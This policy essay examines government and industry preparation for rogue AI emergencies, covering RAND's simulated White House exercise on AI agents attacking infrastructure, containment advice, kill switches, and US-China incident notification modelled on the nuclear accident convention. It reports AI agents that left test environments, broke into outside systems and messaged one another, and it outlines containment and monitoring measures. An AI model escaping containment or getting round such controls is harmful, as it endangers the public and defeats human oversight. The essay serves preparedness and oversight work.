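The best argument for preparation is that much of it would be useful even if Vermeer's emergency never happens. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI systems will overthrow governments by force, but argues that many solutions to more immediate dangers, such as poorly controlled military AI, would also reduce the more extreme ones. Food reserves and backup communications would also help after a war or a severe storm, though a stock of digital vermin would not.

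Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, which may be too optimistic. He reports that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe but that no country has acted on their findings.

Companies have more immediate reasons to prepare, since the next incident may start on their own machines. Gruetzemacher thinks that without much more regulation, AI developers are probably the only ones who could stop an adversarial AI before wider shutdowns are needed. He wants each developer to have internal circuit breakers and a clear procedure for reporting worrying behaviour. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A company can test such a system every week, unlike a worldwide shutdown or a nuclear pulse.

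## A simulated White House meeting on an attack by rogue AI agents

Officials can rehearse the meeting where they would decide whether to order a worldwide internet shutdown, even though they can't test the shutdown itself. RAND ran four such rehearsals over two months, starting in spring 2025, using a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that players chose incompatible strategies depending on who they thought was behind the attack.

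### The players and the script

The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet secretaries and agency heads agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the discussion. Each player represented an assigned office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation, so RAND could easily repeat it with different people.

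| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the players had worked in government. Nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official.

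RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Its list doesn't include the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency, CISA, works with operators of critical infrastructure, or the Department of Energy, which can issue emergency orders for the power grid. It also doesn't include anyone from an AI company.

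The script had two turns, set in late 2025 or early 2026.

| Turn | What the players learned | What they had to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who did it. | Whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent more attacks |
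| 2, a week later | Autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Their motives are unknown. | What to do next |

In both turns, an expert briefed the players and answered questions, and the players discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared. At the end, the facilitator asked them to reconsider what they had recommended in the first turn.

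### How the suspected attacker changed the plan

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

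The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attack could be disastrous. If the United States blamed China for something an AI had done, it could start a war while the agents kept spreading. It might also mistake a Chinese attack for the work of an AI and share details of its network defences with China.

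The choice may be less stark in practice. A president could quietly put some forces on alert and still ask Beijing what it was seeing on its own networks. In every session, players said it would help to set up a back channel to China for this purpose before a crisis.

Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they couldn't tell, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. That is worrying because officials would know least in the first hours, when a mistaken military response could be hardest to undo.

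Players identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. The label slightly overstates the case for isolating a data centre, since its other tenants would lose service. But isolation is probably the most useful of these steps in the first hours, because strengthening defences usually takes much longer.

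The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that attribution could be harder than in the game, where the players received a definite answer after a week. Hugging Face and OpenAI took nine days to find the link, relying heavily on OpenAI's own records. Nobody died in that incident, but after 26 deaths, as in the game, a president would be under much more pressure to act before the source was known.

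### Shutting systems down and fighting back

In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure by taking it offline. They doubted that the government could do either on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that made and ran them.

The players resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors to decide what to protect first. The list has entries as broad as energy and health care, so the players could not use it to choose which pumping station to disconnect.

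Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because a hacked robot might ignore a software command. Foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate, since many robots are imported. In two sessions, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. An attacker who learned to trigger the switches remotely could stop every car that had one. A hand-operated switch would be safer, but much slower to use on thousands of machines.

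In the second turn, players in every session wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, an option that Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise, doubts in his own paper. The players also wanted rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent and ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis.

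Players wanted to capture and analyse copies of the AI quickly, to find out who had made it and whether the attack was an accident. Many noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need a standing arrangement with AI companies. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

The participants also wanted to understand the AI's motives, because the agents in the script did not communicate. METR and Redwood's investigators could later study the motives of OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI shared its transcripts. If the agents ran on stolen weights, there might be no company with transcripts to share.

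In every session, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend against AI, and wanted a plan to keep developing it during an attack. Continuing development could conflict with the wish to isolate data centres, since the defenders would need some of the same computing power. The players who asked for a shutdown plan did not specify which data centres should stay on.

### The public and failing networks

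Players discussed the public's reaction in two of the four sessions. In the first turn, they wanted to keep panic from interfering with the response. In the second, they disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some favoured a kind of civil defence, in which people might even destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

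The objection to destroying machines seems stronger. A householder can't easily tell whether a robot is infected, and removing its battery would usually be enough.

All four groups recommended working with companies, allies and civil society on a large scale. But players in only one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed for this. The problem has been familiar since the Morris worm, but it is easy to overlook in a game where everyone is in the same room.

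Players in every session also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. They thought the agents might have damaged the existing systems beyond easy repair.

### What a two-hour game can show

Exercises like this are useful for revealing gaps in what people know, such as when experienced officials ask for a list of vulnerable systems and nobody can supply one. The exercise is much weaker evidence of what a real president would do, or of whether any of the proposed measures would work.

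The script determined some of the results. Many players said that responding effectively to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but in the script the agents had already spread around the world. The script also stated as fact that AI agents were responsible, so the exercise could not test whether officials would believe such a report or how long they would argue about it.

The players' decisions also had no real consequences. They could recommend disconnecting a power station without cutting power to a real hospital, and no company's lawyers could object. This may have made drastic action look easier than it is.

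Smith and colleagues recruited people who were interested in AI or whose work it might affect, partly through recommendations. A real committee might include members who had never considered a rogue AI. RAND's analysts identified the main issues from written notes. They report how many sessions an issue came up in, but not how many players favoured each response. RAND also made small changes to the script between sessions, so differences between groups might be partly due to the script.

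RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, such as better-protected infrastructure or a way for players to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those sessions with the first four could show whether faster attribution leads to better decisions. RAND may also ask players to criticise a finished response plan, which would be a harder test than asking them what they wish they had.

Some gaps in a plan appear only when people have to carry it out. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans aren't enough. To prepare for a rogue AI, officials could call a real data centre on a Saturday night and time how long it takes to reach someone allowed to disconnect a customer.

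### RAND's 2025 recommendations and what the United States has done

Proposals for the federal government to prepare for AI emergencies predate the game. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested borrowing methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and loss of control was one of their three scenarios. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues made 12 recommendations on detecting a loss of control, escalating the response and containing the system. The table combines some of them and compares them with the situation in the United States in late 2026.

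| Stage | Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control | Partly done: federal agencies have defined a control incident, but each developer sets its own criteria |
| Detection | Develop standard, reliable tests | Partly done: the government has a process for measuring cyber capabilities, but it is classified |
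| Detection | Share information, including by tracking computing resources | Partly done: developers can report incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| Escalation | Write escalation procedures and practise them | Recommended to developers but not required |
| Escalation | Consider mandatory incident reporting | Done in California, with New York and Illinois to follow in 2027; no clear federal duty |
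| Escalation | Create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers | Partly done: California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers |
| Escalation | Improve coordination between sectors and countries | Begun, through a White House task force and talks with other governments |
| Containment | Prepare rapid and flexible containment measures | Recommended to developers; the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill |
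| Containment | Protect model weights and build in security from the start | Recommended to developers |
| Containment | Advance containment and alignment research, build safety cases and foster a safety culture | Mostly left to companies, six of which have made voluntary commitments |

Most of the federal entries are voluntary. Five of the 12 recommendations are wholly or mainly for developers and researchers. The government could not have carried those out alone, but it could have required more of the companies than it has.

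There is no shared definition of loss of control yet. Stix and colleagues list several laws and proposals that refer to it, including SB 53, the EU's rules and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. SB 53 and the federal agencies differ on whether a loss of control has to hurt anyone before it counts as an incident.

A 2023 executive order required companies to report very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before RAND made its recommendation on computing resources.

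The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA on severity scores and planned responses partly supplies the escalation thresholds that Somani and colleagues found missing, because a company that follows it will know when to stop a test. The advice doesn't cover when an incident is serious enough for the government to call a meeting like the one RAND simulated.

The White House task force may also struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security because it does not include CISA, experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). RAND's players needed contacts with those operators when they asked which systems to disconnect and how to coordinate with the owners.

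The October practices give specific advice on containment. They advise developers to run agents on single-use machines where possible, allow them to contact only approved addresses, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise having both people and AI systems try to defeat these controls before relying on them. Single-use machines and a strict list of approved addresses would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to exchange messages and reach the internet.

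These measures are only useful early. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. The second turn of RAND's game begins in this situation.

Federal planning for the emergency itself is less advanced. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, told agencies to add AI to their existing incident response plans. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the plan an ambitious foundation but still a "high-level blueprint" that left open who has the authority to do what. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the same instruction at a NIST workshop in May 2026 but were still "sketching the problem space", according to their *AI Incident Management* slides. In November NIST listed an update of its main guide to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

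*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. The senators also wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape closed test environments.

### The companies' plans for a public revolt

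Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October 9. The executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water.

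OpenAI told Curi that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. Amodei gave the same timeframe when he warned about agents taking over the internet, so the insiders may partly be repeating one another. Their prediction is still significant because they are building these systems, and predicting a disaster so soon is bad for their own business.

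The planning that Curi describes has more to do with politics than with stopping an AI. It includes testing worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives thought that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would reach for after a catastrophe. They assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would run into difficulties:

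- Many members of Congress know little about the technology.
- The economy depends heavily on the building of AI infrastructure, so slowing it down could be costly.
- Anyone can already download many open-weight models.

All three obstacles are real, but they are also arguments that an AI company would like Congress to hear. Legislators will need technical advice after a disaster, and the companies will have much of the relevant knowledge. If Congress hears mainly from them, it may learn a lot about why a shutdown is hard and little about what the companies could have done earlier. Drafting laws now, with advice from independent researchers, would make Congress less dependent on the companies.

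The public may not care much whether a rogue agent or a person misusing a model caused an attack. Curi expects a fight over blame in either case. She cites a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. A company could blame the criminal in a case like that, but not if an agent had left its test environment without instructions.

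### Joint drills between companies and agencies

The best-documented joint drills are two that CISA ran in 2024, before the incidents of 2026, with AI companies, federal agencies and international partners. The first, a four-hour exercise in June, simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Microsoft took part and, in CISA's press release, praised the exercise for promoting learning and information sharing.

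CISA used the drills to write a guide to how companies and agencies should work together during an AI security incident. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft in the second drill, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This gave them a chance to find faults in the guide before anyone needed it. CISA published the guide in January 2025.

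These drills are only partly relevant to a rogue AI. Participants practised sharing information and coordinating a response, which would be useful in any AI incident. But the drills dealt with cybersecurity incidents, where participants could assume a person was attacking. A drill for a rogue AI incident would also have to test whether a developer can recognise its own agent as the intruder and find every running copy.

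In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs exercises on AI failures that involve no attacker. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos after someone has used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. In-Q-Tel's 2026 presentation *AI Incident Response Guidebook* warns that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

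OpenAI did not say in its statement to Axios whether government agencies join its exercises. The October practices advise developers to rehearse reporting as well as detection and shutdown, so developers have good reason to invite the agencies that would receive the report. A realistic drill could start with the alert OpenAI received on July 19 and measure how long the company and the agencies take to identify Hugging Face as a victim.

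## Warning other countries, from Chernobyl to the US–China channel for AI incidents

An AI agent can reach a computer abroad as easily as one nearby, so a government that learns of a rogue AI may have to warn other countries. No treaty specifically requires this. In 1986, governments did agree on a treaty requiring warnings about nuclear accidents, after the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion for almost three days.

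### Chernobyl, April 1986

| Event | Moscow time | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor explodes at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine | April 26, 1:23 a.m. | – |
| Authorities begin evacuating Pripyat, the nearest town | April 27, about 2 p.m. | About 37 hours |
| An alarm sounds at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant | April 28, about 9 a.m. | About 56 hours |
| Soviet television announces an accident | April 28, 9 p.m. | About 68 hours |
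| Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, speaks about it on television | May 14 | 18 days |

The alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant went off because a worker had radioactive dust on his shoes. Managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent staff home. Other Swedish stations then reported similar readings, and the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, officials said they knew of no accident. That evening, the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident in a few sentences.

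The silence did the most harm inside the Soviet Union. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture and got into milk, and children who drank it absorbed the iodine in their thyroid glands. Tablets of ordinary iodine can block this, but they work best just before exposure or within hours of it. By 2005, doctors in the affected parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. The UN's scientific committee on radiation attributed a large share of them to contaminated milk. Officials could have advised people not to drink the milk at almost no expense, though nobody can say exactly how many cases a prompt warning would have prevented.

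Doses were much lower abroad, so the delay in telling other countries probably caused few deaths there, but it left them less time to prepare. Poland learned of the fallout from its own instruments and began handing out iodine on April 29, eventually to more than 10 million children. If Soviet officials had called on Saturday, April 26, Poland could have started before the cloud arrived.

### The Early Notification Convention

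Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It took effect a month later. The drafters worked quickly partly because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject in January 1985.

A country must give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The duty covers reactors of every kind, fuel and waste sites, transport, and radioactive sources in industry and medicine. The country where the accident happened has to:

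- notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and exact location of the accident
- promptly send what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather, its measurements and the protective steps it is taking
- send updates, and answer affected countries' questions as far as it reasonably can.

Each member also names a contact point, and these have to be available around the clock.

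The convention allows countries to give notice of accidents with nuclear weapons but does not require it. The five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would give such notice voluntarily. The convention sets no penalty for late notice or silence. Countries can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but several major powers have opted out of that clause.

The record since then is mixed. Japan informed the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Three weeks later, the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had not been told beforehand. Japan considered the release too weak to endanger another country, and the convention leaves that judgement initially to the country responsible.

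In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, and no country reported a release. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, probably the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied being the source. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. Russia released few details, and several of its radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad.

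The closest parallel to an AI incident may be a Spanish case from May 1998, when a steelworks near Algeciras melted a radioactive source hidden in scrap metal. The plant's detectors missed the release, and laboratories in France and other countries measured the fallout before the Spanish regulator heard of it in June. A duty to notify starts only when somebody knows there is something to report, so Spain had not concealed the release.

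### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. In April 2025, Xi Jinping also called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

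The four-phase procedure for AI that is often attributed to the plan takes its phases from China's general Emergency Response Law. A national standards committee, TC260, applied them to AI in guidelines it issued in September 2025. The guidelines, written for companies that offer generative AI, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest how to build on them.

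| Phase | What the guidelines ask of companies | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Prepare before an emergency | Safety policies with set thresholds; direct channels between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, including what goes into and comes out of a model | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; a watch by computing providers for AI systems that copy themselves |
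| Response and rescue | Act swiftly | Suspend or restrict access to the model; report to regulators, the public or both |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess how the response went | Investigations that don't assign blame; regular exercises |

The safety policies in the first row are known in the industry as frontier safety policies. In them, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if a model has them. Zhang and colleagues want China to require companies to have such a policy before they can offer a model to the public. China already makes companies register and test public models, so this requirement would add to an existing procedure.

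The poor record of voluntary policies supports making them compulsory. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a policy, but none had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its own policy to drop a commitment to pause development. But even a compulsory policy would mostly help before an incident. Zhang and colleagues say they are interested in the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

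In early 2026, China's regulators had to respond to a misbehaving agent, the open-source OpenClaw, which had spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned in March that OpenClaw could misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Officials restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents in real time and stop any risky behaviour they found. The danger was fairly small, and the response was quick and mostly limited to warnings.

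The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This overstates what China has, which is mainly an entry on a list and voluntary guidelines. The article's criticism of Australia holds up better. It argued in February that Australia would probably handle an AI incident as a cyber incident, with the wrong people involved, and that the country needed practical lines of communication abroad. Seven months later, OpenAI's late notice about the Medicare portal reached a general inbox.

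Zhang and colleagues' proposals also omit warnings to foreign governments. A Chinese company that followed all the proposals would tell its regulator, which would have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published lists of what they had agreed on.

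| Subject | Written commitment | What officials have only said |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both lists: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting in or by November | Bessent expects the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release |
| Incident channel | Both lists: a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents | Bessent: it will be a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents |
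| Military crises | Chinese list: the armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | – |
| Guardrails | None published | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed |
| AI in military decisions | None published | Bessent: a human must be involved |

The two lists describe the channel's purpose differently. The White House referred to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term doesn't appear in the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The difference is probably only one of vocabulary. The lack of any definition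 is more serious, because the two countries classify incidents differently at home. China's ten categories include cyberattacks that people carry out with AI, which the US definition of a control incident excludes.

The governments also have not published a threshold. The written texts mention incidents of any size, Bessent speaks of "serious" ones, and ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the original proposal as covering incidents that could threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as of mid-November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nothing published since has settled either point.

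Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Without an agreed text, it is hard to say which wording is right or whether the difference matters. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he had rejected worldwide rules.

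Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions he gave of it. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a human, which would leave smaller operations to machines. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote a week later that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement wouldn't require either country to report an incident.

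The United States and China have therefore committed in writing only to talk and to set up a channel, which is still more than existed in August. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural time to publish the missing details.

### The record of military hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a text link, which gave leaders time to translate and think. The two countries first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in 1967, when the United States explained why its aircraft were heading towards a ship that Israel had attacked. The Soviet Union might otherwise have read the flight as an intervention.

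Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have done worse. The two presidents have had one since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, US officials still struggled for hours to reach anyone senior. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on the day the US shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials tend to see hotlines as a safety device, while Beijing has often treated contact as something to withdraw when relations are bad.

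The same could happen to the AI channel. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. It is encouraging that Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the US tightened its chip rules. Contact between technical staff might also survive a quarrel better than a line between ministers, because refusing a routine call sends a weaker political message.

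A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the crews. An alert about a rogue AI would have to get from a diplomat to the people who run power stations and data centres within hours.

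### What an AI notice would have to contain

The convention's list of what to include in a warning is a good starting point for AI incidents, since a country facing a rogue AI needs to know much the same things as one facing fallout.

| Question | Nuclear notice | AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Time, place and kind of facility | When the agent was active, what it did and which foreign systems it reached |
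| What is spreading? | Type and amount of radioactive material | Which model it is, whether copies of the weights have got out and what hardware they need |
| Where might it go next? | Weather and water conditions | Accounts, stolen credentials and software flaws it has used |
| How can others detect it? | Radiation measurements | Network addresses, file names and the times of known activity |
| What has been done? | Evacuations and limits on food | Which copies the operator has stopped and which it can't account for |

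An AI notice should also state whether anyone instructed the agent, because the recipient will want to know whether it is under attack. If the sender isn't sure, it could say so and send the rest of the notice, as countries do under the convention when they don't yet know the cause of an accident.

A first message could be very short. "An AI agent from our country entered this server on this date through this address" is enough for the recipient to start looking. A fuller account can follow, as it does under the EU's code for AI companies.

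### Why a government might keep quiet, or not be believed

A government that sends a notice admits that a company or agency on its territory has lost control of something dangerous, and it may face claims for damages. If the agent came from a secret military project, the notice would reveal the project. The same problem led the drafters in 1986 to make reporting weapons accidents voluntary. An AI notice also carries a risk that a nuclear one doesn't, because to explain how the agent got out, the sender may have to describe a flaw that still exists in its own computers, and a rival could use it.

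The US government often won't know about an AI incident right away. Private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. The government can't alert Beijing to an incident that a developer has not yet noticed or reported, so reporting rules limit how quickly the channel can carry a warning. American developers have no clear federal duty to report an incident.

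The country receiving a warning has its own reasons to doubt it. A government whose deliberate attack went wrong would also say that its agent had acted without instructions. A government could also send a false warning to trick a rival into disconnecting its networks, and a rogue AI might forge one. The US and Chinese governments already have little trust in each other. In the same interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. RAND's players recognised that officials could make the situation much worse by guessing wrong about who was behind an attack.

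A notice that gives a network address and a time would avoid some of this doubt, because the recipient could check its own logs for a connection from that address without having to trust the sender. A match would confirm the intrusion, though not the motive. Codes agreed beforehand would guard against forged notices.

### Fallout crosses a border visibly and an agent may not

The Soviet Union admitted the accident at Chernobyl on the day Sweden detected it. When a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in 1957, it contaminated a large area of the Urals, but little of the fallout left the country. The Soviet government did not acknowledge that explosion until 1989.

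Radiation is unusually hard to hide because nobody can delete it and many countries measure it all the time for their own reasons. The mixture of isotopes shows whether it came from a reactor, a bomb or a factory, and weather records show roughly where. The convention has no penalties, but governments know that if they stay silent about a large release, their neighbours will probably find out within days. Knowing this may encourage honesty more than anything in the convention itself.

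An AI agent leaves traces too, but it can route its traffic through a third country and alter the logs, and its victim may not notice anything. Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not who was responsible for it, and Australian officials learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI told them. A treaty copied from the nuclear one would lack the independent detection and tracing that make the original work tolerably well.

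Governments could build a partial substitute. Victims in different countries often hold different pieces of evidence, such as the server name that Hugging Face found. Collecting these traces in one shared place would make it riskier to stay silent about an incident. Chatham House recommends that several countries investigate jointly and attribute incidents publicly together. It also suggests that outsiders monitor AI systems through their public interfaces, as financial regulators look for odd patterns in a market. Such monitoring could catch a misbehaving commercial product, but not an agent inside a laboratory, where the agents of July 2026 started.

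### Agreements drafted in advance and the Manchester Compact

Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements now for use in an AI crisis, because there will be no time then to negotiate from scratch. Each draft would fix the agreement's scope, main duties, wording and how to check compliance. Governments could choose the remaining provisions from a set of modules to suit the crisis. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they bring the agreement into force.

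Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were willing to sign. The case makes the idea look a little better than it should, because the amendment was added to an ozone treaty that already had members, money and a secretariat, and AI has nothing similar. The nuclear convention may be better evidence, because its drafters also had a text to work from and finished in months during the Cold War. But they had the IAEA too, and a disaster that no government could deny.

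The drafters in 1986 postponed the hard question of weapons accidents by settling for voluntary notice, and forty years later it is still voluntary. A draft agreement on AI that leaves out military systems to win early support could also leave them uncovered for decades.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles in place first.

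The G20 is a sensible place to try. Its members include the United States, China and most other countries with large AI companies, as well as countries like Australia that are more likely to receive a warning than to issue one. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Trump has rejected global regulation, and China's foreign ministry says the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). A compact that both countries could accept might be very general.

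Britain could make a modest request on incident disclosure. It could ask every G20 government to name one office that answers at any hour, and to promise to pass on a short first warning within a day of learning that an AI system from its territory has entered computers in another country. Governments could test the contact list twice a year with an unannounced call, which would at least show which offices answer. They could do all this without agreeing on how to regulate AI.
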